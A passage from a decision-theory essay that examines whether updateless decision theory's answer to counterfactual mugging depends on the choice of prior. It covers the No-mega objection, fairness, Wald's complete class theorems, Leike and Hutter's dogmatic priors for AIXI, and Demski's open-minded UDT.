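In his replies to the 2020 post, Nesov pointed out that the agent is never actually in the state of knowledge that the usual calculation assumes, in which it has learned the description of the thought experiment but not how the coin landed. He asked why the agent should forget the coin and not the thought experiment as well, and answered "No reason". Under UDT, the agent is meant to forget everything and choose one plan for all eventualities. Forgetting only the coin leaves a problem that somebody can solve,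 which is a good reason for a theorist to study that smaller problem but not much of a reason for the agent to hand over $100.

There are two problems with looking for a better reason in what the agent believed at some earlier time, when it would have wanted to commit itself. The agent hears about the game and the coin together, so any beliefs early enough to leave out the coin leave out the game too. It is also unclear how far back to go. Someone's childhood beliefs may include a religion that they have since rejected, and few people would want to carry out the plan that looked best to them then.

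Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) raises the same question within academic philosophy. Its cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. The agent ranks its strategies by its initial credences, or degrees of belief, and then takes the action that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. Meacham considers three readings of "initial". The first is the credences the agent started with, but he finds this uncomfortable because using the first credences seems no less arbitrary than using the last. He prefers the second, which he calls ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. The third, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

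The first two readings don't lead to the middle standpoint, because an agent forms its first credences before it meets Omega, and an agent with no evidence has no evidence of Omega. The third leads there only if we count Omega's offer as part of "the agent's situation" but leave out the fact that the coin has landed tails. Both are part of the agent's situation, so we would again need a reason to include one and not the other.

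Meacham also answers critics who ask why an agent should use its initial credences instead of its current ones. If they assume that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected utility by current credences, they have assumed that the standard theory is right. Otherwise, he says, we should judge the rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That may be a fair test in the cases he discusses, where agents knowingly choose acts that lead to disaster because they can't bind themselves in advance. It is less useful for counterfactual mugging, because intuitions about paying Omega are divided, and we would be choosing between initial and current credences to fit the verdict that the choice was supposed to support.

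A second version of Meacham's rule, which is relevant to the 2010 exchange, covers an agent that is unsure what its initial credences were. The agent weights each candidate prior by how likely it now thinks that prior is to have been its own. Suppose it can't tell whether its prior was the one in the 2020 table or one that was certain of Omega's game. Refusing is better by $2,525 under the first prior, and paying is better by $4,950 under the second. The agent should then pay if it is more than about 34% confident that its prior was the second. Evidence about its own prior can therefore change the answer, and the proof requested from Omega in the 2010 exchange would be worth having. The weighting is only a way to proceed when the agent doesn't know what it would believe if it forgot both the coin and Omega, and it still doesn't permit the agent to forget the coin and remember Omega.

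Even "forget only the coin" can leave it unclear which prior to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. Omega looks inside. If the marble is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, provided that the agent would have paid on blue. The stakes are equal, so the agent should pay if the probability of red is above one half and refuse if it is below. But the agent's estimate of that probability has risen and fallen over years of investigation, and Omega also shows it a chart of prices from a prediction market on the marble's colour. If the agent once thought red 60% likely and later thought it 40% likely, it should pay according to the earlier estimate and refuse according to the later one.

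This difficulty is easy to miss with a fair coin because nearly everyone assigns heads the same probability before the coin lands. It is worse in versions that use a digit of pi instead, because the agent would have to forget one fact of arithmetic while somehow still knowing the rest.

UDT's reason for counting the heads world applies equally to No-mega's world, so it isn't a reason to choose the middle standpoint either. The only remaining reasons seem to be convenience and the convention that the author of a problem decides what is in it.

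### Whether No-mega is unfair

One might also exclude No-mega as unfair. Causal decision theorists have long made the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, which they say punishes people for being rational. In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one could design a problem to defeat any theory, for instance by having a mind reader give $1 million to agents who follow evidential decision theory. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does "in the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to whether the agent takes one box, not to how it reached that decision.

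No-mega seems to pass the same test, since it pays anyone who would refuse Omega and doesn't single out UDT agents for punishment. Those it pays include causal agents, people who simply dislike being asked for money, and UDT agents whose priors favour refusing.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares also set aside problems that punish an agent for what it would do in a *different* problem. Their example is a mind reader who gives $1 million to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent has nothing to decide when it meets the mind reader, and whether it gets the money depends on what it would do in Newcomb's problem. No-mega has the same structure, so if the dilemma is the meeting with No-mega, the problem is unfair.

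But the dilemma could also be Caspian's whole box, where both predictors respond to the same choice and the agent knows the odds before choosing. Read this way, the problem is as fair as Newcomb's.

A defender of paying can't easily insist on the narrower reading, because it would exclude Omega as well. If heads and tails are separate dilemmas, then Omega also rewards behaviour in a different dilemma, since it pays on heads for what the agent would do on tails. Counterfactual mugging is fair only if both outcomes of the coin belong to the same problem, and the definition doesn't require us to include both outcomes but leave out No-mega. We have to decide which possibilities belong to the problem before we can ask whether it is fair.

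Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that the standard has any neutral reading. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he quotes a wording that counts "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". This makes it clearer that Omega may reward what the agent would have done, but "the dilemma at hand" is as vague as before. Schwarz himself objects to the word "depends". If dependence is evidential, evidential agents will often do best in fair problems. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz vaguely sees a reading on which the paper's theory does better in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks this reading is tailored to the theory.

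Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge some of the difficulty in a footnote. They imagine having a copy of Fiona, the agent who follows their theory, and punishing anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while other agents might win. The game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, even though its payoffs depend only on what people do. No-mega isn't unfair in this way, because it rewards a fixed act, refusing, and a UDT agent that assigns No-mega a high enough probability will refuse and collect the money.

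This also suggests that fairness was the wrong complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares need the notion to say when an agent's poor results count against its decision theory. In the 2020 table, UDT's results aren't poor, because refusing is the better policy if the prior is accurate. If the prior wrongly leaves out No-mega, the agent may do badly, but then its beliefs are inaccurate and the problem isn't a fair test. The critic hasn't shown that UDT performs badly in either case, but the critic claimed only that UDT doesn't always pay Omega, and fairness has no bearing on that.

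### What the stipulation settles

An author is free to stipulate that, in the prior, only Omega's game depends on how the agent responds to Omega. The outside incentive B is then zero, and UDT pays while causal and evidential agents refuse, so the thought experiment distinguishes UDT from the other two theories. One commenter under the 2020 post agreed with its main point but still thought this was the most useful way to ask what UDT does in a given problem, provided people remember that other influences may exist.

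The stipulation may be literally true of some agents. A commenter in the 2016 thread described agents that care only about a given set of worlds, as if these were boards in an abstract game. The example was a chess program that learns to beat one fixed opponent. Such a program leaves the physical world out of its calculations entirely, rather than judging it improbable. Dai's original rule is similar, since the algorithm begins with a list of the programs it cares about. If Omega's game is the only program on the list, the algorithm pays without having to consider No-mega.

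For an agent whose prior covers everything that might happen, the stipulation is false, and we can't infer from the verdict on Nesov's problem what that agent will do if Omega turns up. The answer depends on the sign of 4,950w + B, and the problem specifies neither w nor B. The other member opened the 2010 exchange by reporting that they had got Nesov to admit he didn't know what he would do if he met Omega in real life, because nobody knows whether beings like Omega outnumber beings like No-mega. Nesov replied that the problem was never meant as a situation somebody might encounter, since nobody could credibly expect to observe that Omega is trustworthy. The other member wasn't satisfied and wanted a decision theory that works in real life. They said that causal decision theory works fine "locally" and that its recommendations don't become unclear whenever somebody imagines another predictor.

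## Whether other rules that use a prior can be steered the same way

One reply to the claim that causal decision theory works fine "locally" is that causal and evidential agents need priors too, because they compute their posteriors from them. Someone who could choose an updateful agent's prior could make it do almost anything, so dependence on a prior is not a defect specific to UDT. This reply is strongest if it starts with Nesov's original problem, without No-mega.

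### The coin is already part of the prior

A sufficiently biased coin reverses UDT's answer. If h is the prior probability of heads, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars on average, which is positive only if h is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the coin has a 99.5% chance of landing tails, paying loses $49.50 on average, so a UDT agent refuses. UDT's answer therefore already depended on a prior, and No-mega only adds a second number to the calculation.

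The prior is easy to overlook because the problem seems to supply it. Demski notes in *In defense of open minded UDT* that it does so only partly. A theorist can copy the prior from the description of Newcomb's problem, but in counterfactual mugging Omega begins by reporting that the coin has landed tails, so the theorist has to work back to a prior in which heads still had a probability of one half. Demski adds that a strict subjectivist about probability can't call any coin "really fair". Even odds describe somebody's ignorance of how the coin lands. Anyone who insists that one half is the *right* prior for Omega's coin is already relying on a standard for choosing priors.

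Causal and evidential agents are also sensitive to the probabilities they assign, though not to h. Once they hear that the coin landed tails, they refuse to pay whether h was 0.5 or 0.005. But suppose that an updateful agent, after listening to Omega, gives probability r to there being a philanthropist nearby who hands $10,000 to anyone who pays Omega. Paying is then worth 10,000r − 100, so the agent pays if r is above 1%. Nesov's conditions exclude the philanthropist, but on the usual reading they exclude No-mega as well.

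An added possibility makes a target *action* best for an updateful agent when q > D/(M + D), the same inequality as for steering a UDT agent with an added world. Here, the possibility's probability q and the target's shortfall D come from the posterior. In the philanthropist's case, D is $100 and M is the $9,900 that a payer keeps after paying, which gives the same 1% threshold.

### Wald's theorem

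A much older result, from the statistician Abraham Wald, makes the point general. Wald studied problems in which someone sees some data, doesn't know which of several possible states of nature produced them, and has to choose an action. What he called a decision procedure is a policy, since it assigns an action to every possible set of data. Its *risk* in a given state is its average loss if that state is the true one.

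One policy *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy dominates it. A policy is *Bayes* if, for some prior over the states, no other policy has a lower average risk. The definition of domination doesn't involve a prior, so we might expect many admissible policies not to be Bayes.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, shows that under weak conditions, for any policy that isn't Bayes, there is a Bayes policy whose risk is at least as low in every state. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, gives a version for problems with finitely many states, in which every admissible policy is Bayes for some prior.

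We can see why in Omega's game by plotting each policy as a point, with its payoff on heads along one axis and its payoff on tails along the other. Paying is the point (10,000, −100) and refusing is (0, 0). Wald's theory also allows an agent to randomise. If Omega rewards an agent on heads in proportion to its chance of paying on tails, the randomised policies form the line segment between the two points.

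A prior determines which points are equally good. For a given h, these are the points with the same value of

h × (payoff on heads) + (1 − h) × (payoff on tails)

and they also form a straight line. To find the best policy, we slide this line towards higher payoffs until it is about to leave the set of available policies. If h is below 1/101, the last point it touches is refusing, and if h is above 1/101, the last point is paying. At exactly 1/101 it lies along the whole segment and all the policies tie. The threshold is therefore the slope of the segment in another form.

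*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the same argument for the general case. We can draw a hyperplane (a flat surface) through the point representing any admissible policy, with all the available policies on one side and everything that would dominate that policy on the other. The hyperplane's tilt gives the relative weights of the states, which are the prior.

Randomising can rule out an option that neither original policy dominates. Suppose Omega offered a third option, with $90 to pay on tails and $4,000 to collect on heads. Neither original policy dominates it, because it costs less than paying on tails and earns more than refusing on heads. But an agent that paid the full $100 half the time would average $5,000 on heads and lose an average of only $50 on tails, which is better in both cases. The third option is therefore not best for any h, since it beats refusing only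 if h is above about 0.022 and beats paying only if h is below about 0.0017.

The theorem isn't specific to UDT. It also applies to updateful agents in the problems that statisticians usually study, where payoffs in one state don't depend on choices in another, so updateful and updateless agents act alike. Any admissible policy for running a clinical trial, however odd, is therefore one that some updateful Bayesian could follow. The claim "some prior yields this verdict" is true of expected-utility reasoning in general.

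But Omega's game is not one of those problems. Paying is undominated, so it is the best policy for some values of h, but no value of h makes an updateful agent pay once it knows that the coin landed tails. Wald's theorem is about ranking whole policies, and an updateful agent ignores that ranking when payoffs in one world depend on choices in another. It would pay only if something like the philanthropist rewarded it in the world where it pays.

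People normally cite results of this kind, called complete class theorems, in *favour* of using a prior. The forum post *Complete Class* presents them as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known arguments from axioms or from sure-loss bets. An agent that only wants to avoid dominated policies can do so by adopting a prior and maximising expected utility. But the theorem doesn't specify which prior to adopt. The more broadly the theorem applies, the less we learn about an agent from knowing that it maximises expected utility under some prior.

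If a problem has infinitely many states, however, an admissible policy may not be Bayes unless the problem meets fairly strong conditions of compactness and continuity, as Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*. They restore the guarantee by allowing priors that give some states an infinitely small but positive weight. Conversely, a Bayes policy may be dominated, even in a small problem. If the prior gives tails a probability of 0, paying Omega is tied with paying Omega and then burning another $50, although the second policy is worse if the coin lands tails.

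### Doing without a prior

If every prior-based rule can be steered, one response is to use a rule that needs no prior. The standard candidate is the minimax rule, which picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. In Omega's game, a policy of paying loses $100 in the worst case and a policy of refusing loses nothing, so the minimax rule selects refusing, whatever the probability of heads.

A minimax agent still behaves as if it had a prior. Chaganty proves that finite problems meeting mild conditions have a minimax policy that is also optimal under a "least favourable" prior, meaning one under which the best policy does as badly as possible. In Omega's game, any h of 1/101 or less is least favourable, since the best an agent can then expect is $0, which it gets by refusing.

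The minimax rule is also easier to steer than UDT. Suppose we add a world in which someone takes $200 from anyone who would refuse Omega. Refusing now has a worst case of −$200 and paying still has a worst case of −$100, so a minimax agent with only these two options pays. It does so however unlikely the new world is, because the rule ignores probabilities. A UDT agent could disregard that world if it gave it a low enough probability.

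### The dogmatic prior

A defender of updateful agents can still make one reply to Wald's theorem. The theorem concerns a policy chosen for a fixed list of states, whereas a real agent keeps learning, so even an agent that starts with a strange prior might see enough of the world to correct it.

Leike and Hutter show that this need not happen, even to AIXI, one of the most thorough learners anyone has defined. They prove that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected future reward is not too close to zero. They call this a *dogmatic prior*.

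The construction begins with an ordinary universal prior. Averaging all computable environments by their weights in this prior gives a single mixed environment, ξ, which represents everything the agent originally expected. Rewards are scaled so that the value of any future lies between 0 and 1. Next, choose the policy π that the agent is to follow and a small positive number ε, and build the dogmatic prior in two steps:

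1. Define a new environment, ν. It behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π prescribes. From the agent's first deviation onwards, it gives a reward of 0 at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
2. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture ξ a weight of ε/2.

These weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior permits. Only their proportions matter, so ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). The new prior is still universal, because ξ contains every computable environment and keeps some of the weight.

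Suppose the agent has followed π for a million steps. Updating moves weight from one hypothesis to another only if they assigned different probabilities to what the agent saw. Since ν copies ξ while the agent follows π, both assigned the same probability to every observation, so their shares of the weight are the same as at the beginning.

Suppose ε = 0.1. The hell environment then has a share of 10/11, and the original mixture has 1/11. The theorem covers every history in which the agent has followed π and π's expected future reward under the original mixture is still above 0.1. After such a history, the agent compares two options.

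If it takes the action that π prescribes, it can go on following π, and then ν and ξ offer the same prospects, so it can expect more than 0.1. If it takes any other action, ν gives it 0 and ξ gives it at most 1, the highest value there is. The most it can expect is

(10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1 ≈ 0.091

so it follows π. In general, following is worth more than ε and deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always smaller.

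| ε | Share of the hell environment | Following π is worth | Deviating is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | more than 0.5 | at most 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | more than 0.1 | at most 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | more than 0.01 | at most 0.0099 |

If the agent deviated from π once and earned any reward, that would refute ν. It could run this test at any time, but it calculates that the test is a terrible gamble, so it never finds out whether ν is true. It still learns in the ordinary way from whatever following π reveals, and its estimate of how well it is doing converges on the truth.

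A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each mistake. If the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI stay forever at any slot machine with a positive average payout, even if other machines pay far more.

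They also measure the damage with a score that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the weights come from its own prior. If the weights come from the original prior and AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent could get. A policy of doing nothing gets almost the maximum score under some universal prior.

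If the agent has a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can make any policy π AIXI's only optimal one. The agent could live through only finitely many histories, and after each of them π's expected reward under the original mixture is still positive. Setting ε below the smallest of these expected rewards ensures that the agent never abandons π. The construction requires π to be computable, but every policy for a finite lifetime is, because it is a finite table of actions that a program can store. Without a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can still bring AIXI's expected reward as close as we like to that of any computable policy, in every environment.

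Choosing a different universal prior does much less harm to agents that only predict. On a computable sequence of bits, it changes the number of mistakes they make by at most a constant. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can't avoid the evidence against a bad hypothesis. But an agent that acts sees only the results of what it does, so a dogmatic prior can keep it from taking the actions that would reveal the prior's errors.

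Leike and Hutter say that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, which learn from rewards and choose by expected reward under a prior. They give one notable exception, which requires that no mistake in the environment is permanent and that the agent cares about rewards further and further ahead as time passes. The best policy under the prior then eventually does as well as one chosen with full knowledge of the environment. This exception fits the construction, since a hell that the agent can leave is a much weaker threat.

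### The god who rewards not eating apples

In the comments under Demski's essay, Wei Dai gave an everyday version of the reply. Demski had argued that a UDT agent with a broad prior would obey imaginary lizards. Dai asked whether this problem was particular to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then never eat apples. Dai couldn't see how this differed in principle from a UDT agent refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch.

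The god has the same advantage as the hell environment. Suppose a lifetime of apples is worth 1 unit of utility, the reward after death is worth 1,000, and the agent thinks the god exists with probability g. The agent gives up apples if g is above 0.1%. Because the god does nothing before the agent dies, everything the agent sees in its life is equally likely with or without the god, so g never changes. The agent's prior therefore decides whether it gives up apples, even though it updates faithfully throughout its life.

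The god is easier to believe in than an environment built to enforce an arbitrary policy, and abstaining from apples is the sort of thing people do for religious reasons. But the case isn't quite parallel to Lizard World, because the god would reward the agent itself in the world where it abstained, whereas the lizards would reward it in a world it knows it isn't in.

Nesov drew the same distinction in the comments under the 2020 post, when he compared the falling refrigerator with the funding agency. He granted that causal and evidential decision theory are also sensitive to the prior. For those theories, he said, theorists have a familiar routine of idealising the situation at hand and taking the prior from that, without ever considering anything outside it. The routine leaves out things like the refrigerator, which lands inside the situation, but for UDT it leaves out things like the agency,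 which acts from outside.

Nobody publishes an analysis of Newcomb's problem where the opaque box might explode, so nobody complains that causal decision theory gives the problem no clear answer. UDT looks unusually sensitive to such possibilities partly because its critics stopped setting them aside when they came to UDT. But in Nesov's analogy, a UDT agent does have more to worry about than a causal agent, because it has to consider agencies in every laboratory it might have found itself in, and not just refrigerators that might fall in its own.

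### Newcomb and anti-Newcomb

In another LessWrong exchange, participants tested the reply on a case where the two kinds of agent do treat the prior differently. They considered Newcomb's problem alongside an "anti-Newcomb" predictor who rewards agents who would take both boxes if they faced Newcomb's problem. One participant was annoyed that a UDT agent's strategy depends on its prior and not only on its posterior, and had no idea how anyone would work out prior probabilities for the two predictors.

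Someone replied that this problem wasn't specific to UDT. They said causal decision theory "sweeps the problem under the rug", because by the time a causal agent decides, it has put all its probability on the situation it is in. A causal agent that could rewrite its decision rule beforehand would want to prepare for whichever predictor was more common, so it would need the same prior probabilities as a UDT agent.

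Suppose that an agent will face exactly one of the two predictors, that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time as before, and that the anti-Newcomb predictor is always right and pays $1 million.

| Prior probability of Newcomb's problem | Would take one box | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | $660,000 | about $341,000 |
| 1/3 | $330,000 | about $670,000 |

A causal agent always takes both boxes and gets the right-hand figure in each row, while an evidential agent always takes one and gets the middle figure. A UDT agent takes one box if the prior probability of Newcomb's problem is above about 50.5% and both boxes if it is lower, so it gets the larger figure in each row. Another participant made the same point without numbers, saying that UDT does as well as causal decision theory if anti-Newcomb predictors are more common, and better if Newcomb predictors are more common.

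How well all three agents can expect to do depends on how common the two predictors are, but only the UDT agent considers this when choosing. It does better as a result, as long as its prior is accurate. If its prior is badly wrong, it may do worse than an agent that ignores how common the predictors are.

The critic argued that this gives causal decision theory a practical advantage, because its agents can act on what the universe actually looks like. Hardly anyone can say what a universal prior implies about rare predictors, so the critic thought that being able to ignore possibilities one has ruled out "is a big deal". Another comment mocked UDT by proposing an even better theory, defined as whichever theory gives its users the highest expected lifetime utility under a chosen prior. The commenter professed to have no idea what this theory would recommend in any situation, but said that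 was no reason not to adopt it, since it was optimal by definition.

The joke is fair, but it doesn't rebut the reply. A causal agent avoids estimating how common the predictors are by making the same choice regardless and accepting whatever it earns. That may be sensible if the estimate would be worthless, but then the advantage of the agent's rule is that it is easier to use. The agent also still has a prior that someone could steer through events in its own world. If it saw the two boxes and thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that someone would fine it $1 million for taking both, it would take only one.

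### Parity and its limits

The reply does answer the claim that only UDT can be steered by a choice of prior. AIXI updates on everything it sees, yet a dogmatic prior can make it follow almost any policy. Dai's apple-avoider shows that the same can happen with a prior a person might conceivably hold.

These rules can still differ in how sensitive they are to the prior. Even if every policy is recommended by some prior under both of two rules, one rule might change its answer after a slight adjustment and the other only under a bizarre prior. Sensitivity also depends on which part of the prior we adjust. Moving Omega's coin from h = 0.5 to h = 0.005 changes a UDT agent's answer but not an updateful agent's. Raising the philanthropist's probability from 0.5% to 2% changes the updateful agent's answer, but a UDT agent with a fair coin and no other outside incentive would pay either way. These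 two cases don't show that either rule is more sensitive overall.

Showing that a fault is common does not make it harmless. A critic who thinks that dependence on a prior makes UDT's answers arbitrary can accept every theorem here and say the same of AIXI. Leike and Hutter more or less do, concluding that AIXI is a "relative theory" because every optimality result they know of for it either depends on the prior or is trivial. They treat this as a reason to look for better priors and better definitions of optimality, not as a defense of other rules that use a prior. Whether someone could exploit the agent by choosing its prior is a separate question, since the person choosing the prior in these proofs gains nothing from it.

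Dai asked whether the problem affects UDT *more* than other decision theories, which can't be determined just from the fact that steering priors exist for both. Demski replied that he thought UDT had it "significantly worse", because an updateful agent can at least gather evidence about whether its gods exist.

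## Whether evidence can remove the added predictor's influence

Demski complains that a UDT agent can't use evidence to remove the influence of beings in other worlds, because it keeps weighting every world by its prior probability. But a UDT agent responds to evidence in many problems, including Dai's urn of red and white balls. To judge the complaint, we need to know how the urn problem differs from No-mega's world.

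### When UDT acts as if it had updated

A commenter under the 2020 post gave a simpler case than the urn. An agent will find a red button, a green button and a truthful sign. The prior gives a 75% chance that the sign offers $5 for pressing red and a 25% chance that it offers $5 for pressing green.

| Policy | Red sign (0.75) | Green sign (0.25) | Expected under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press red | $5 | $0 | $3.75 |
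| Always press green | $0 | $5 | $1.25 |
| Follow the sign | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |

If the sign offers $5 for pressing green, a UDT agent presses green. It still gives the red-sign world three times as much weight as the green-sign world, but this doesn't change its choice, because nothing it does when the sign is green affects what it earns when the sign is red.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state the general condition. We can split the expected utility of a choice φ according to what the agent might observe:

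E(U | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) × E(U | φ, o)

Each observation o corresponds to one branch, which contributes one term to the sum. A UDT agent chooses as if it had updated on its actual observation when φ has a negligible effect on the probability of any branch and on the expected utility of the other branches. The other terms are then effectively the same for every choice, so they don't affect which choice is best.

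With a small change, the button example no longer meets the condition. Suppose that in the red-sign world somebody also pays $2 to any agent that would press red under a green sign. Always pressing red now has an expected value of 0.75 × $7 = $5.25, more than the $5 from following the sign. A UDT agent that sees a green sign will therefore press red and earn nothing, even though it can tell that it isn't in the world where the $2 is offered.

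No-mega does the same thing with larger sums. Omega's arrival rules out No-mega's world, but a UDT agent chose its response to Omega by giving that world its full prior probability, which is one half in the 2020 table. The commenter who proposed the buttons thought meeting Omega would work like seeing the green sign and leave the agent with far more influence over Omega than over No-mega. The post's writer correctly replied that a single decision affects both worlds.

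Evidence about predictors can still be useful to a UDT agent. In another example from *Understanding Trust*, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads. In Version A, Omega considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. UDT then pays if those tosses put the probability of heads below 10/11, so it uses them exactly as an updateful agent would. In Version B, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and UDT pays regardless of which ones it saw.

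The same distinction applies to No-mega. Suppose an agent using the 2020 prior reads a report before meeting either predictor. The agent had a 99% chance of reading this report in Omega's game but only a 1% chance in No-mega's world. Whether the report helps depends on which response No-mega predicts.

| What No-mega predicts | Gain in Omega's game from paying after this report | Loss in No-mega's world from paying after this report | Better response |
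|---|---|---|---|
| The response of an agent that had read whatever this one actually read | $2,450.25 | $50 | Pay |
| The response the agent would have made in Omega's game, whichever report it read there | $2,450.25 | $4,950 | Refuse |

In the first row, the report reduces No-mega's influence almost to nothing, as it would for an updateful agent. In the second row, the report does not change the verdict. Evidence can therefore weaken an added predictor's influence if the predictor's payments depend on the agent having seen that evidence. Omega's arrival can't weaken No-mega's influence this way, because No-mega predicts how the agent responds to that arrival.

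### Lizards and gods

The lizards reward a policy as a whole, whatever the agent has seen on Earth. If the prior is split evenly between Lizard World and an Earth where Omega will certainly offer its game once, the agent refuses to pay whenever the lizards' reward is above $4,950. At $6,000, refusing has an expected value of $3,000 and paying has one of $2,475. These expected values stay the same even if the agent first spends 30 years on Earth without seeing a lizard.

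The lizards don't obviously harm the agent here, since refusing also saves it $100 on tails. The problem is clearer if the lizards want something plainly bad on Earth, such as burning $100 every week. If the reward were large enough, a UDT agent would burn the money for the rest of its life, even after knowing for decades that it would never collect the reward. An updateful agent would stop as soon as it knew where it was.

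Dai's god who rewards people for not eating apples influences an agent in a different way, because the evidence hasn't ruled the god out. Demski calls this the heaven/hell problem, as opposed to the lizard world problem. The table below adds a god who publicly strikes apple-eaters with lightning, to show how evidence can affect each kind of agent.

| Hypothesis | Probability after years of ordinary life | Can still influence an updateful agent | Can still influence a UDT agent |
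|---|---|---|---|
| A god who rewards abstainers after death | Unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| A god who visibly strikes apple-eaters | Close to zero | Hardly | Hardly |
| Lizard World | Zero | No | Yes |

A UDT agent can ignore the lightning god because years of watching people eat apples safely would be very unlikely in that god's world. The agent's choices after such years therefore have almost no effect on its expected utility there. The two kinds of agent differ only in the last row, which is what Demski means when he says that UDT has his problem in addition to Dai's.

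### What an updateful agent can do about its gods

In his reply to Dai, Demski also argues that UDT's extra problem is harder to solve. An updateful agent has some tools for dealing with heaven and hell. It can update on evidence, since each hypothesis about a god specifies how probable the agent's observations would be if that god existed. It can also use a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Demski mostly trusts such a prior either to make the probabilities of gods respond sensibly to evidence or to make them low from the start because gods take longer to describe. Finally, people can give the agent direct feedback on its value estimates, for instance by telling it that it expects too much from giving up apples.

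Demski thinks that none of these tools works on Lizard World. UDT uses only the prior probability of the lizard hypothesis, so how well the hypothesis fits the evidence doesn't matter. Favouring simple hypotheses won't especially count against the lizards either, because they may reward behaviour in many worlds, in which case a description of them needn't single out Earth. Feedback can correct what the agent expects on Earth, but it doesn't reduce the prior weight of Lizard World.

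His argument about evidence holds for lizards who reward a policy regardless of what the agent has seen, but the table of reports shows that it doesn't hold for every added predictor. The argument also matters less than it might seem, because evidence often doesn't help updateful agents either, as the examples of the apple god and the dogmatic prior show. The argument about feedback seems sound, since feedback is just another observation to a UDT agent.

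The argument about simplicity is the weakest, and Demski calls part of it questionable. A penalty for long descriptions lowers a hypothesis's *prior* probability, which is what UDT uses. If the penalty is large enough to deal with strange gods, it might deal with strange lizards as well. Dai asked why good priors wouldn't solve the whole problem by giving such beings little weight, and nothing in Demski's list rules that out.

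Demski is therefore right that a bad prior is harder for a UDT agent to overcome. Suppose an updateful agent starts with odds of a million to one against the truth. Twenty observations that each favour the truth by two to one will bring the odds to about even. A UDT agent gets the same benefit in problems like the urn, but not where a world that the evidence has ruled out rewards what the agent does in the actual one. If the prior is accurate, this isn't a defect, because an agent that ignored the lizards would do worse on average. Demski's complaint therefore also depends on agents having priors we shouldn't trust. He says agents need broad priors to learn, and that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense. Dai thought this was a philosophical problem about what our priors should be, and had little to do with learning.

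### Paying for the same coin forever

Demski's essay opens with a different case, meant to make readers doubt that an agent should keep caring about a world that the evidence has ruled out. Omega asks for $100, the agent pays, and Omega then returns every week, forever, with the same request about the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

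UDT recommends paying every time. To keep the totals finite, Demski assumes that later money counts for less. If each week's money counts 0.1% less than the previous week's, paying forever costs the equivalent of $100,000 on tails and brings in $10 million on heads. The policy is worth $4.95 million under the prior, 1,000 times the value of the original game, and refusing is still worth nothing. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers will feel foolish giving up so much for "the 'heads' world that never was". For those who don't, he offers a version where Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of the coin.

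Several commenters on *In defense of open minded UDT* would happily keep paying. One said the case seemed no different from a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week, and asked why Demski didn't raise the stakes instead. These objections are good because by the hundredth visit the agent has no more evidence about the coin than it had on the first, so someone who thought it right to pay then has no new reason to stop. Demski accepted that the scenario conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and said Lizard World was the better motivation.

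### Two conditions for learning

The essay then defines two ways an agent might eventually "face facts". Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ conditioned on the first n observations the agent actually makes.

*Learning-UDT:* for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning:* at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

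Learning-UDT applies to every n at once, including zero, so the agent must eventually do what is best under its original prior as well as under all the later ones. It can't do this in the game with a single repeated coin, because paying every week is best under P₀, while refusing every week is best under the probabilities updated on tails. Learning-UDT is therefore best understood as a restriction on the prior. An agent can meet it only if the choices that are best under P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on eventually agree, which means that refuted worlds must eventually stop affecting its decisions.

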